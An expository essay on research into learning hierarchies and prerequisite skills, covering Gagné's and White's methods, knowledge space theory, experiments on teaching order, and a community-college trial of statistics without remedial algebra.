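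By repeating questions, a researcher can also estimate how often learners slip, even without knowing who has the skill. Suppose 85 pupils out of 100 know their division facts, each slips on one question in ten, and nobody guesses correctly. On two questions, about 69 pupils will get both right and about 15 exactly one. If the chance of a slip is *b*, the ratio of the first number to the second should be (1 − *b*) ÷ (2*b*). Here the ratio is about 4.5, which gives a *b* of about 0.1, matching the assumed slip rate.

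The slips produce false exceptions even if the necessity claim is true. If 60 of these pupils can also do long division, and each answers one question per skill, about 5 will get the long division right and slip on the simple fact. With two questions per skill, only about one in 120 such pupils will get both long divisions right and both facts wrong. Owston (1979), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to the "Test of Inclusion"*, extended the model to estimate the share of people who have only the higher skill, and the uncertainty in that estimate. The necessity claim implies that this share is zero, so an estimate well above zero relative to its uncertainty counts against the claim.

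Estimates of this kind generally assume that one slip does not make another more likely. But a pupil who misreads the division sign will miss every division question and appear to lack the skill. Small samples can also hide exceptions. Even with perfect tests, if all 60 people in a sample who have the higher skill also have the lower one, the true rate of exceptions could still be nearly 5 percent. An evaluator worried that one model in twenty might be an exception would need more than 60 cases.

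Dayton and Macready (1976) developed a more general method that can test a whole hierarchy. It is a latent-class model, in which each learner belongs to one of several groups that the researcher cannot observe directly. Each group has a particular combination of skills that the hierarchy permits. The researcher estimates the size of each group and the rate of slips and lucky guesses on each question by finding the values that best explain the learners' answers. She then checks how well those values fit the answers.

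The link between division facts and long division permits three groups: pupils with neither skill, with the facts only, and with both. Let these be 15, 25 and 60 percent of pupils, with slips on 10 percent of questions and lucky guesses on 5 percent. The share who get long division right and the fact wrong should be

(0.60 × 0.90 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.15 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.062

Even a perfect prerequisite would produce about 6 apparent exceptions in 100, so there would be reason to doubt the link only if the count were well above that, such as 15.

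In practice the researcher does not know these rates and needs enough data to estimate them. One question per skill gives four possible patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 100 percent, so there are only three independent figures for estimating six unknowns. Two questions per skill give fifteen figures for ten unknowns. Larger hierarchies have far more unknowns. Ünlü (2007), in *Nonparametric item response theory axioms and properties under nonlinearity*, mentions an experiment in which 50 questions had between several hundred and several thousand permitted combinations. He warns that the estimates may then be unreliable unless the researcher adds assumptions, and that assumptions the data do not support can bias them. A researcher who allows high rates of error can also explain away real exceptions, just as carelessness could account for all the failures at clock reading.

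### Knowledge spaces

In 1985, Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced knowledge space theory, which replaces the diagram with a list of the combinations of skills that learners can have. Each combination is called a knowledge state. The simplest version of the theory begins with a relation between pairs of skills. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) uses p ≤ q to mean that mastery of q implies mastery of p. A set of skills is a possible knowledge state only if it includes the prerequisites of every skill in it.

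Take three skills: division facts, subtraction and long division. The written method for 852 ÷ 6 requires both of the others, so division facts ≤ long division and subtraction ≤ long division. Three skills can combine in eight ways, and five of these are knowledge states:

- none of the skills
- division facts only
- subtraction only
- division facts and subtraction
- all three

If long division requires both division facts and subtraction, no pupil should be able to do long division while lacking either of the other two skills. A teacher who sees a pupil do long division can therefore infer that the pupil knows division facts and can subtract. If a pupil doesn't know division facts, the teacher can infer that the pupil can't do long division. But if the pupil does know them, the teacher can infer nothing about subtraction. The possible combinations of skills also show what a pupil is ready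 to learn next. A pupil who knows only division facts can learn subtraction, and then long division.

These inferences shorten testing. Ünlü repeats an example by Falmagne and colleagues with six algebra problems. In principle, a pupil could be able to solve any of 64 combinations of these problems, but the proposed prerequisites leave only ten possible states. If pupils never slip or guess, a test that chooses each problem based on the previous answers can identify any pupil's state with at most four problems. The online mathematics tutor ALEKS uses the theory to assess and teach students, and *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) applied it to language models.

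The theory also allows for alternative routes to a skill, which a relation between pairs of skills cannot represent. Resnick and Wang gave the example of a child who says which of two rows has more objects. She can either count both rows or pair the objects off. Of the eight combinations of counting, pairing and comparing, the only impossible one is comparing without either of the others. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) describes the general form of this idea, called a surmise system, in which a skill can have several alternative sets of prerequisites. A child who can compare but not count fits such a system. However, a teacher who finds that a child cannot count must also check whether she can pair objects before concluding that she cannot compare the rows. An evaluator of AI models would likewise have to test for every route to a dangerous capability before concluding from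 a failed test that a model lacks it.

### Inferring a skill and learning it

The relation p ≤ q describes which skills learners have, not how they acquired them. In the ten-state algebra example, the proposed diagram makes calculating how far a car travels in five and a half hours at 52 miles per hour a prerequisite for simplifying 4x⁴y⁴ · 2x · 5y². Nearly every student who can simplify the expression may well be able to solve the car problem too, since schools teach distance and speed earlier. But a student could learn to simplify the expression without ever having seen a word problem.

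A test of the higher skill can accurately predict whether a learner has the lower one because the higher skill uses the lower skill, because the curriculum teaches the lower skill first, or because learners pick up both at once. Only the first explanation gives good reason to expect that teaching the lower skill will help learners acquire the higher one.

Resnick and Wang noted that skills can form a perfect scale even if practicing the lower ones doesn't help much with the higher ones. They therefore wanted researchers to test scaling and transfer separately.

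To test transfer, a researcher has to teach the skills. Resnick and colleagues taught young children two sorting tasks in both orders. In the easier task, the child placed objects in a grid where each row and column had a sample showing, for instance, that everything in a row was red. In the harder one there were no samples, and the child had to work out the rule from objects already in the grid. If the easier task is a prerequisite, children should learn the harder one faster after it. Children who learn the harder task first should then find the easier one almost effortless, because they must have learned it along the way. Both predictions held. The researchers also expected the easy-first order to take fewer attempts overall, but the difference was not significant.

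The Australian researcher Richard White proposed extending this design to whole hierarchies by teaching the skills in every possible order, each order to a different group, and seeing which worked best. Three skills have 6 orders, six skills have 720, and Phillips and Kane's 33 addition skills have more than a trillion trillion trillion. White accepted that for larger hierarchies researchers would have to go back to something like Gagné's original design, with a proper statistical test in place of the indices.

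## What studies of students' skills found

Researchers who tested learning hierarchies on students usually confirmed some of the proposed links between skills and had to drop others. The share that held ranged from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, depending partly on the subject matter and partly on how the researchers defined and tested the skills.

Gagné drew much broader conclusions from his first data, which came from seven ninth-grade boys in his number-series study. According to *Instructional theory* (2024), an older essay on the debate, now online, he took their results to confirm that knowledge rests on specific underlying abilities, which teaching can supply. He thought a measure of general aptitude would not reliably show how people differ in what they bring to a particular task. Later he argued that children develop intellectually by learning such abilities.

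Curriculum writers used learning hierarchies before anyone had tested much of the idea. The American Association for the Advancement of Science built its elementary science program on hundreds of linked skills that children were supposed to have by the end of sixth grade. In 1973 Gagné said the program was not a learning hierarchy because it was too large for anyone to validate properly. *A Study Investigating a Hierarchical Model Relating to Stoichiometric Calculations* (Whelan, 1982), a master's thesis that reviews the research on science teaching, also describes a 1969 chemistry hierarchy with 86 basic objectives and 82 optional ones. Nobody had validated that hierarchy either.

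### White's list of faults

By 1972 there was enough research to fill Walbesser and Eisenberg's 78-page book *A review of research on behavioral objectives and learning hierarchies*, which also proposed an index for judging links. Richard White's review the following year was much more critical. According to Whelan's summary, White found that almost every study tested too few people, defined the skills loosely, asked only one question per skill, or left the tests until the end of the course. Some studies did not teach the skills at all. Because of these faults and the lack of a statistical test that allowed for slips, White concluded that nobody could draw a meaningful quantitative conclusion about even one link in any hierarchy.

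Small samples can hide exceptions, and a slip on a single question can create a false one. Loose definitions of a skill can also create false exceptions. For example, a researcher might treat "subtracts" as the lower skill and long division as the higher one. A pupil who cannot borrow will fail a question like 52 − 38, but she can still work out 852 ÷ 6, where the subtractions are 8 − 6, 25 − 24 and 12 − 12. She looks like an exception because the researcher's definition of subtraction includes borrowing, which this division problem doesn't require.

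White objected to late testing because learners may forget skills in a different order than they learned them. The evidence for this was weak, since it came mainly from Gagné and Bassler's geometry study, in which the later test used different questions from the first. Children who seemed to have forgotten a skill may only have had trouble applying it to new questions. By 1976 White was more willing to rely on tests given after a course.

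He also applied three of the indices then in use, including Gagné's and the one from Walbesser and Eisenberg, to the same data. They gave very different results, so a hierarchy could look sound or unsound depending on which index its designer chose.

### White's procedure

In 1974 White set out a nine-step procedure for avoiding these faults. The researcher starts with a precise description of the final skill and works backwards by asking Gagné's question, then asks experienced teachers and subject specialists whether the result is reasonable. White advised including every link that seems plausible, because testing can only remove links from the diagram. He also advised leaving out verbal knowledge, such as definitions, since the teacher can supply it in the instructions.

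Next, the researcher splits the skills into narrower ones and tests whether a pupil can have one without the other. For example, she might split "divides by a one-digit number" into problems with a zero in the answer, like 612 ÷ 6, and problems without one. She gives some pupils at least two questions of each kind. If any pupil gets all the questions of one kind right and all those of the other kind wrong, perhaps by writing 12 instead of 102, she treats the two as separate skills.

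She then writes a self-teaching program covering all the skills, with at least two questions on each skill immediately after the passage that teaches it. At least 150 people work through the program. Finally, she applies White and Clark's test of inclusion and drops any link whose exceptions would be too unlikely, usually with a probability below 5 percent, if only slips and guesses caused them.

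This procedure is strict in that it allows no real exceptions. But it also treats a link as valid until there is evidence against it, so a bad link can survive even a study of 150 people if nearly all of them have the lower skill.

Alan Griffiths, the Canadian researcher who supervised Whelan's thesis, raised other objections in 1979. He argued that if all the students learn from the same self-teaching program, the results may apply only to that way of teaching. A general prerequisite should also be necessary for students who learn from a teacher. He also called for a separate test of transfer.

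### How many links held

Beeson followed White's procedure closely in a 1977 study of electrical science. The final skill was calculating quantities in electric circuits. After testing the materials on tenth-graders and revising them, Beeson gave the program to a total of 166 students in five classes. Beeson judged each link between a lower and a higher skill by three standards. The strictest allowed no exceptions apart from slips and guesses, and the others allowed 1 percent or 5 percent of students with the higher skill to lack the lower one.

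Two other studies from the 1970s used less careful methods but also reported how many links in their hierarchies held. Gower, Daniels and Lloyd (1977) studied the mole, the unit chemists use to count atoms and molecules. They drew one hierarchy of ideas based on practical experience and another of theoretical ideas. McKeen and Eisenberg (1973) had college students help construct a hierarchy for a mathematical task, revised it with three successive groups, and then used it to teach stronger and weaker students separately. Whelan reports the results for circuits and the mole, and *Instructional theory* reports those for mathematics.

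| Study | Links tested | Links that held |
|---|---|---|
| Beeson, electric circuits, no real exceptions allowed | 34 | 21 (62%) |
| Beeson, electric circuits, up to 5 percent exceptions allowed | 34 | 27 (79%) |
| Gower and colleagues, the mole, practical ideas | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| Gower and colleagues, the mole, theoretical ideas | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| McKeen and Eisenberg, mathematics, stronger students | 72 | 85% |
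| McKeen and Eisenberg, mathematics, weaker students | 72 | 33% |

Beeson's results are the most trustworthy of these. If all 34 links had been sound, a 5 percent cutoff would have wrongly removed one or two at most, so chance cannot explain the removal of 13. The six links that held only when Beeson allowed some exceptions could still guide a teacher, but they do not support the claim that the lower skill is necessary for learning the higher one.

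Many of the failures involved facts, or "verbal information", some of which Beeson had included in the hierarchy along with the skills. No link from a lower skill up to a fact held by the strictest standard, and only one held when Beeson allowed 5 percent exceptions. Students could apparently state a fact about circuits without having the skills placed below it in the diagram. This supports Gagné's 1968 decision to restrict hierarchies to skills. It also means that a correct answer to a factual question is poor evidence that a student has any particular skill.

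The figures for the mole are weaker than they look. Gower and colleagues tested 42 students but analyzed only the top and bottom 27 percent, about eleven in each group. Comparing the strongest and weakest students makes almost any two skills look connected, because the strong students have most of the skills and the weak ones have few. They also judged each link by Walbesser's consistency ratio, which even unrelated skills can pass. Although both methods made links easier to find, two-thirds of the links between theoretical ideas failed. Gower and colleagues thought their results supported the hierarchies, but Whelan thought they counted against them, and the results fit his view better.

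Each idea in that study also had four questions, which covered recall, comprehension, application and analysis. A student might recall the definition of a mole but be unable to use it in a calculation. Combining the four questions into one score mixes facts with skills, so some links may have failed because the researchers did not measure just one skill at either end.

The gap between stronger and weaker students in the mathematics study has at least two possible explanations. The hierarchy may have described how stronger students approach the task, while weaker students used other routes. Or the stronger students may have had nearly all the skills, leaving little room for exceptions to the hierarchy. Siedl and McKeen (1974) looked for different routes by building separate hierarchies for matrix algebra from the work of stronger and weaker students. The two hierarchies did not differ enough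 to meet the researchers' criterion for calling them different. However, both groups worked on their instructors' problem sets, which may have led them to organize the topic in similar ways.

Students' ability cannot explain every difference between hierarchies. In a 1972 study by Bass and Montague, the same ninth-graders' results supported a hierarchy for one physics task but not the one for balancing a cart on a slope.

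### Was the question settled?

In *Past and future research on learning hierarchies* (1974), White and Gagné cited recent studies and declared the question of validity nearly closed. They recommended turning to six other areas that had received little research. Only a year earlier, White had found no firm evidence for any link. Gagné had also written in 1973 that validity was difficult to demonstrate, according to Miller's *Scientific Literature as Hierarchy*.

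Their judgment was premature. The same year, Phillips and Kane showed that a partly random order of addition skills could do almost as well on Gagné's test as the planned order. In 1977, Beeson used White's method and still had to drop more than a third of the links. The studies White and Gagné welcomed may well have been better than those of the 1960s, but a few good studies of particular topics cannot show whether an untested hierarchy in another topic is right.

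Cotton, Gallagher and Marshall concluded in 1977 that nobody had yet properly tested transfer, meaning whether learning the lower skills helps with the higher ones. Resnick and Wang had called in 1969 for tests of transfer as well as of the pattern of skills, and Bergan was still calling for them in 1980. Most researchers checked only the pattern because testing transfer took much more work.

Miller, a librarian writing in 1982, acknowledged that many studies cast significant doubt on the whole concept of learning hierarchies, although some recent ones had been more successful. She thought researchers had tried to validate it in the wrong way. She considered the theory valid because it resembled how people search scientific literature, moving from guides and encyclopedias to indexes and then to original articles. Her argument is an analogy and includes no evidence about what learners can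 do.

Other critics thought that testing hierarchies on students was pointless because the links were true by definition. *Instructional theory* describes two versions of this argument, both from 1975. Soulsby argued that if a chain of learned responses is by definition a sequence of single responses, nobody can learn the chain without learning the responses. Phillips and Kelly (a different Phillips from the one who tested addition) argued that the order of the subtasks is part of what a complex task means. They concluded that a person drawing up a hierarchy needs to know physics or mathematics, but little psychology.

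This is a good argument about some links. Anyone who uses the written method for 852 ÷ 6 must find how many sixes go into 25, because that is one of the steps, and it would be odd to test 150 pupils to check this. But a link that is true by definition cannot have real exceptions, and many of the links researchers proposed did have them. Experts had thought those links reasonable, and a specialist in physics or mathematics might well have accepted them too.

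### Dividing the skills more finely

Many disagreements about prerequisites are disagreements about what the higher skill is. In the 1960s, Raven gave six tasks to 160 children between five and eight years old. The children found momentum easier than mass or speed, and speed came last, even though momentum is defined as mass multiplied by velocity. Raven concluded that children's understanding follows an order of psychological development, which a logical analysis of the subject does not predict.

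However, Raven was testing an intuitive grasp of momentum. A child who can't multiply may still know that a heavy truck does more damage than a bicycle going at the same speed. Griffiths also pointed out that the children could not directly see the objects whose speeds they had to compare, so the speed task may have been hard for reasons unrelated to understanding speed.

In *A Study Investigating Two Hierarchical Models*, Murray repeated the comparison with more narrowly defined skills. He separated qualitative skills, such as judging that one car is faster than another, from quantitative ones, such as judging that it is twice as fast. He counted pupils as having the concept of momentum if they could solve a numerical problem with it. He gave 197 pupils in grades one to eight two questions on each skill. The results supported the logical order, with small changes, but not Raven's.

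Murray's evidence is weaker than it sounds. He tested only one class per grade, and such a wide range of ages can make even unrelated skills look linked. He also set the problems to whole classes and relied mostly on written answers, while Raven had tested each child individually. Still, both results could be correct. A child can have a rough idea of momentum without understanding speed as a quantity, but still need that understanding to calculate momentum.

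Test data did not always support more finely divided hierarchies either. Griffiths proposed a hierarchy of eight skills leading to an understanding of the mole in chemistry and tested it on 269 tenth-graders, with quizzes during the course and a test at the end. None of the three statistical methods he applied, including White and Clark's, supported his hierarchy. All three suggested other arrangements, and he eventually accepted one with seven of the eight skills.

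Whelan followed a similar plan for stoichiometry, the calculation of how much of each substance takes part in a chemical reaction. The final skill was working out how much of a product two substances will make when there is too much of one of them. For example, a student might be asked how much water 4 grams of hydrogen and 40 grams of oxygen will produce. A mole of hydrogen gas has a mass of 2 grams and a mole of oxygen gas has a mass of 32 grams, so there are 2 moles of hydrogen and 1.25 moles of oxygen. Two moles of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to make two moles of water, so some oxygen is left over. A mole of water has a mass of 18 grams, so the answer is 36 grams.

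The solution includes several of the lower skills in Whelan's hierarchy. The student finds the mass of one mole of each substance, converts masses to moles, compares the numbers of moles, and converts moles back to a mass. Whelan checked his list of nine skills with three science educators and revised it before testing. He then tested 180 tenth-grade chemistry students and 57 ninth-grade science students, with two questions on each skill.

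Whelan's hierarchy still failed. A different arrangement of eight of the nine skills fitted the data, but it put three of the simplest ones in an order that made no sense to him. These three were finding the mass of a mole, converting mass to moles, and converting moles to mass. He collected more data on just those skills, and the results matched the order he had originally proposed.

If Whelan had stopped after the first analysis, he would have reported a statistically validated but mistaken order. Other hierarchies that researchers rearranged to fit their results may be mistaken in the same way. Whelan's case also shows that expert judgment and test results can correct each other, since his judgment was wrong about the hierarchy as a whole but right about these three skills.

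In 1963 Gagné thought that a hierarchy could represent a unit of a curriculum, but by 1974 he recommended that it cover a single lesson. Researchers can define and test a few closely related skills much more carefully than a whole course. Whelan objected that a hierarchy for one lesson is unlikely to be of much value to teachers, because they need the least help planning single lessons. As a compromise, he chose hierarchies that cover a topic taught over several lessons.

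### Prerequisite maps and tutoring data

Online testing and tutoring have since made it possible to check prerequisites with many more students. *Refining Prerequisite Skill Structure Graphs Using Randomized Controlled Trials* (Adjei, 2018) reports several attempts, including one with a map of 15 skills for understanding positive and negative whole numbers. Researchers had based the map on studies of how children learn mathematics. The skills included identifying opposite numbers, ordering numbers, and placing them on a number line. The data came from 2,846 students, mostly in seventh and eighth grade, who all answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions.

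Adjei and his colleagues asked whether the map was more detailed than the data could justify. They used it to predict whether each student would answer a question correctly, and measured the typical size of the error, where 0 is perfect. A computer then tried merging each pair of neighboring skills into one, kept the merger that gave the best predictions, and repeated this until only one skill was left. Each merger removed the link between the two skills.

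The best map had 11 skills and an error of 0.3724, compared with 0.3745 for the original map of 15. Other maps with between 9 and 12 skills did about as well. With so many students, the improvement was statistically significant, but it was too small to matter in practice. The students' answers therefore gave no reason to keep several of the designers' distinctions between skills. The merged skills may still have been different, because the test had only 25 questions for 15 skills. At least five skills had only one question each, and students could guess the right answer a quarter of the time. White had complained about this fault 40 years earlier, and a large sample does not fix it.

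Adjei's other data came from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, and its testing feature, PLACEments. PLACEments used a prerequisite map with 495 links, and the map's designer had helped write the Common Core standards. When a student misses a question, the system tests the student on the prerequisites shown on the map, then assigns practice on each skill the student got wrong. A skill counts as mastered once the student gets several problems in a row right, usually three to five, without hints.

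If a link is real, a student who masters the lower skill quickly should also master the higher one quickly. Adjei tested this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with others. In words, the formula was

problems needed for the higher skill = *a* + *b* × (problems needed for the lower skill) + *c* × (the student's past performance) + adjustments for difficulty

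A link passed if *b* was clearly above zero and the formula explained at least a tenth of the variation between students. Including past performance matters because students who are good at mathematics will master both skills quickly even if the skills are unrelated. Adjei considered only the 104 skills with exactly one prerequisite on the map, and only 24 of those links had data from 50 students or more.

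Some students needed a very large number of problems, so Adjei ran the analysis three ways, once with the raw numbers and twice with adjustments that reduce the influence of extreme values. Only six of the 24 links passed all three analyses. He also asked teachers to rate how important each lower skill was for solving a problem that used the higher one. The 21 who replied thought 16 of the links were good, but many doubted the other eight, even though one of the writers of the national standards had made the map.

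Six out of 24 probably understates the number of real links. Adjei's test had only about 120 students per link on average, so it could easily miss a modest effect. A lower skill may also be necessary even if how fast students learn it does not predict how fast they learn the higher one. For example, all the students may need to know their division facts for long division, but keeping the columns straight may be what slows them down.

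These records are also poorly suited to finding exceptions, because PLACEments asks about a lower skill only after a student has missed a question on the higher one. A student who can do long division but does not know her division facts will get the long division right, and the system will never ask her about the facts. This design assumes that the necessity claim is true, so even millions of students' records would not show how often it is false.

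## Does teaching in prerequisite order matter?

Learners often do a little better when a lesson teaches the lower skills first, but many reach the higher skill without that order. Some have done so after skipping a course that their college considered a prerequisite. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed what people learned first.

School records cannot show whether order matters, because schools have already chosen the order. A researcher could instead split 60 pupils into two groups at random, then teach one group division facts first and the other long division first. Random assignment should make the groups about equal in ability and earlier schooling, so a large difference in how the groups do at the end is probably due to the order.

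Phillips wanted researchers to use this kind of experiment to check every statistical method for finding hierarchies. They would write lessons for, say, 20 skills and teach them to one group in the order the method produced. Other groups would get the same lessons in other orders, including one chosen to interfere with learning. They would then compare how much each group learned, remembered and could apply to new problems, how long it took, and how the students felt about it. This would take much less work than White's proposal to try every possible order.

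### Scrambled lessons

Most of the early experiments used programmed instruction because its small steps, called frames, are easy to shuffle. One group worked through the frames in the designer's order, and another got them in random order. Olivier (1971), in *Program Sequence by Ability Interaction in Learning a Hierarchical Task*, listed six such studies from the 1960s. Four, including one by Payne, Krathwohl and Gordon (1967), found no significant harm from scrambling. According to Phillips, the parts of the lessons in studies like theirs depended heavily on one another, so if random order ever does harm, it should have done so there. He also noted that some of these studies had design problems.

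Wodtke and colleagues (1968) scrambled two teaching programs. The one on the anatomy of the ear worked just as well in random order, which is compatible with Gagné's theory, since learning the parts of the ear is largely a matter of learning facts. The one on number bases worked slightly less well in random order. In base five, for instance, "13" means one five and three ones, or 8. A student who has to add 13 and 4 in base five before reading the explanation will probably write 17, and the program will then show the correct answer, 22. After a few corrections like this, she may work out the notation for herself.

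The students with scrambled frames made more errors than the others at first, but fewer by the end. A program in the usual order tends to start with its easiest frames and finish with its hardest, while a scrambled program mixes them throughout. The scrambled group would therefore show this pattern even if both groups learned equally well. Giving everyone the same final test allows a fairer comparison.

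Two later studies of mathematics lessons were more favorable to the planned order. Niedermeyer, Brown and Sulzen (1969) used ninth-grade material, and Brown (1970) used complex problem-solving tasks. Phillips reports that students who followed a hierarchy finished sooner, made fewer errors and did better on a final test of complex problem solving, but this summary covers these and two other studies together, so it is unclear whether each found all three advantages. Brown concluded that order matters for complex tasks even when learners are bright and fairly mature. Davis (1977), in *Effect of Sequence on Learning of Addition and Subtraction of Integers*, cites the 1969 and 1970 studies as evidence against the traditional order.

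Phillips's summary also includes his own experiment with Kane, published in 1973. *Analyzing Learning Hierarchies Relative to Transfer Relationships Within Arithmetic* (Kane, 1971) describes the design. The researchers divided the addition of fractions with the same denominator into 11 skills, tested a large number of children on them, and applied seven methods of finding a hierarchy to the results, which gave seven different orders. They then randomly assigned fourth-graders to the seven orders, and the children worked on programmed lessons for 30 minutes a day until they finished.

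The order made little difference to scores on the test at the end of the lessons or on a test of subtracting fractions the next day. It made more difference to what the children remembered two weeks later. Phillips reports that no order was best on every measure, but that the children who followed the one based on Walbesser's ratios did significantly better than any other group. He counts this as evidence that a hierarchy beats a scrambled order, but all seven orders came from methods for finding hierarchies. The experiment shows that several plausible orders worked about equally well on the first two tests, but it gives little evidence of how a bad order would have done.

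### Why a random order did so little harm

One explanation is that the lessons were short. After reviewing the early studies in 1968, Niedermeyer concluded that researchers had overstated the importance of order, at least for short sessions. A student can remember a puzzling frame for ten minutes until another frame explains it, but probably not for a month. Roe, who had also run such experiments, thought careful ordering did matter in fairly long and complex programs.

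Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. *The Effects of Variations in a Self-Instructional Program on Instructional Outcomes* describes an experiment in which 39 sixth-grade Spanish classes used either an orderly or a scrambled program for 30 minutes a week, without a teacher's help. After a semester, the two groups did not differ significantly in achievement, interest in learning or attitudes to the program. But much of beginning Spanish is vocabulary, and children can learn the words for "dog" and "house" in either order.

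Learners' abilities also matter. Payne and colleagues suggested that students given a scrambled lesson rely on memory and on inductive reasoning, which means working out a rule from examples. Olivier found some support for this with 176 college students training to be teachers. He measured their reasoning and memory, then had a computer teach them the laws of an imaginary science. Inductive reasoning seemed to contribute to performance when the lessons were out of order. A random order may therefore do the most harm to students who are weak at inductive reasoning, and a group average can hide this.

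Some learners had also met the lower skills before the experiment began. In a 1961 study, Mager let six people learn electronics by asking an instructor whatever they liked. All six said they knew nothing about the subject, but they turned out to know quite a lot. He and McCann then let graduate engineers choose their own path through a company training course. No engineer followed the order of the formal course, and training took 65 percent less time than it had for earlier groups. Olivier thought the engineers had probably saved time by skipping what they already knew. His own students could not do this because none of them had studied the imaginary science before. Those who chose their own order did no better than the rest.

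A teacher can also remove the need for the lower skill by explaining the higher one differently. Davis wanted to teach sixth-graders to subtract positive and negative numbers before they could add them. The usual method defines subtraction by addition. To find 3 − (−2), a pupil asks what she must add to −2 to get 3, or uses the rule that subtracting a number is the same as adding its opposite. Davis instead used pictures of thermometers to define subtraction as a change with a distance and a direction. A rise from −2 to 3 is five degrees upward, so the answer is 5, and the pupil does not need to know how to add negative numbers.

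Davis divided 68 pupils into four groups, some of which learned subtraction before addition. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they subtracted at the end. The pupils who learned addition first had forgotten some of it by the final test, because the subtraction unit came in between. There was no sign that addition has to come first, though with only about 17 pupils in each group, the study could have missed anything but a large effect.

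In all of these experiments, students who got the frames in random order eventually saw every one. Natkin and Moore (1972) concluded that learners can usually put the pieces together themselves if they have enough time and information. The experiments are therefore good evidence that teaching order often matters less than designers expect, but weak evidence against the necessity claim, because a student may have learned the lower skill late and only then understood the higher one.

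### Statistics without the algebra course

A better way to test whether a supposed prerequisite is necessary is to leave it out. Alexandra Logue, Mari Watanabe-Rose and Daniel Douglas did this at three community colleges of the City University of New York. New students who did badly on the algebra part of a placement test normally had to pass a remedial course in elementary algebra before they could take a college mathematics course. The remedial course earned no credit toward a degree, and only about 37 percent of students passed it.

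WWC (2018), a review by the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, describes the experiment. In fall 2013, the researchers randomly assigned 907 new students to take college-level statistics with a weekly two-hour workshop, remedial algebra with the same kind of workshop, or remedial algebra alone. Advanced undergraduates or recent graduates ran the workshops, which consisted mostly of practice on difficult topics. Twelve instructors each taught one class of each type, so a difference between the groups could not come from one course having better teachers.

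The three researchers' *Education Next* article, *Reforming Remediation*, reports pass rates for the 717 students still enrolled two weeks into the semester. WWC counts all students, including those who never started the course.

| | Statistics with workshops | Algebra with workshops | Algebra alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 297 | 313 | 297 |
| Passed the course, of those enrolled after two weeks | 56% | 45% | 39% |
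| Passed the course, of everyone assigned | 48% | 36% | 31% |

The second row of pass rates is more reliable because 28 percent of students dropped out of the algebra group with workshops, compared with 17 and 18 percent in the other groups. In both rows, students were more likely to pass the college course than the algebra course meant to prepare them for it.

Douglas, Logue and Watanabe-Rose, in *Community College Students Assessed as Needing Mathematics Remediation*, found that after three years 26 percent of the statistics group had a two-year degree, against 18 percent of the group that took algebra alone. By 2020 the figures were 39 and 34 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The statistics group also earned about $4,600 more that year on average. The researchers attribute the higher earnings partly to students finishing their degrees sooner.

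### Was algebra ever a prerequisite for statistics?

The students in the trial had failed an algebra test, and about half of them passed statistics a semester later. Some students who fail an algebra test can therefore do statistics, but this does not mean that statistics requires no algebra.

Peck, Gould and Utts, in *Mathematics Foundations for Success in Introductory Statistics*, list the mathematics that a first course in statistics uses. Students must be able to put numbers into a formula, for instance, and solve a linear equation with one unknown. Suppose test scores follow a bell-shaped curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 100, and a student has to find the score that separates the top tenth. A table or calculator gives 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the student has to solve

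(*x* − 500) ÷ 100 = 1.28

which gives *x* = 628. This is elementary algebra, and a student who cannot do it will get stuck.

The remedial course covered equations like this one, but also polynomials and quadratic equations, which are not on the list. Peck and colleagues say that some topics in beginning and intermediate algebra are not necessary for introductory statistics. So probably only a few skills from the course are real prerequisites. A student could learn those in the weekly workshop or the statistics class itself, much as Gagné's bright student learns intermediate skills together with the higher one.

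Some students may also have had the skills already. A placement test with a single passing score gives the same result to a student who misses by one point and a student who cannot solve any equation. In the trial, 68 percent of the students with relatively high failing scores passed statistics, close to the 69 percent pass rate the year before among students who did not need remediation. According to Education Next, students with the lowest scores gained as much from going straight into statistics as the others did.

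According to The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit news organization that covers education, the trial excluded students who struggled with arithmetic as well as algebra. The results therefore don't show whether arithmetic is a prerequisite for statistics. The researchers also didn't test whether students could pass statistics without the workshops, so the results can't separate the effect of skipping algebra from the effect of extra help in statistics.

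Some mathematics instructors at the university objected that statistics was easier. Its passing mark was 60 percent, compared with 74 percent for elementary algebra. In *Is Remedial Elementary Algebra Harder Than College-Level Introductory Statistics?*, Logue replied that the two marks aren't comparable, because an instructor can make either course harder by setting harder questions. She thought it more important that the instructors had graded statistics as they usually did.

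If statistics is easier, the gap in pass rates does not show that skipping remediation makes students better at mathematics. But even an easy course can have prerequisites, and passing remedial algebra was not a necessary one for statistics, since many students who failed the algebra test passed statistics at its normal standard.

### Required courses and helpful ones

Passing algebra first may still have helped. In earlier years, 68 percent of students who took statistics after passing remedial algebra passed it, compared with 56 percent of those in the trial who went straight into statistics. But students who pass algebra are probably stronger or more persistent than those who don't, so the algebra itself may explain little of the difference. Requiring the course would also leave far fewer students passing statistics. If 37 of every 100 students pass algebra, all of them take statistics,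 and 68 percent of those pass, only 25 will have passed statistics after two semesters. When students could start with statistics, 56 of every 100 passed it in one semester.

A small advantage for most of the class is enough reason for a teacher to follow prerequisite order. But a college that bars students from a course needs evidence that they would be very unlikely to pass it without the prerequisite, because a student who fails the prerequisite loses the chance to try the course.

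Results from other states suggest that choosing the right mathematics course matters more than completing a sequence. In *The Effects of Corequisite Remediation*, Ran and Lin studied a reform at Tennessee's 13 community colleges that put students into college courses while giving them extra support. Students near the passing score were 15 percentage points more likely to pass a first college mathematics course within a year than similar students who had to take a remedial course first. Much of the gain came from steering students toward the mathematics their programs required. Colleges had been putting most students on the algebra-to-calculus path by default, whatever their program. The reform had no significant effect on how many students earned degrees.

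Xu and Backes (2026), in *New Kentucky research complicates the corequisite course consensus in higher education*, studied college algebra, where elementary algebra ought to matter most. They followed about 43,000 students and compared those who scored just below a cutoff, and so had to take extra courses, with those just above it. Students within a point or two of each other are much alike, so a jump in results at the cutoff is probably due to the extra courses. Neither simultaneous support nor an additional remedial course raised the pass rate in college algebra. A course can therefore fail to help even when it teaches skills that the next course clearly uses. The result doesn't show that students can do college algebra without elementary algebra, since students near the cutoff probably knew much of it, and some may have taken the remedial course without learning what they lacked.

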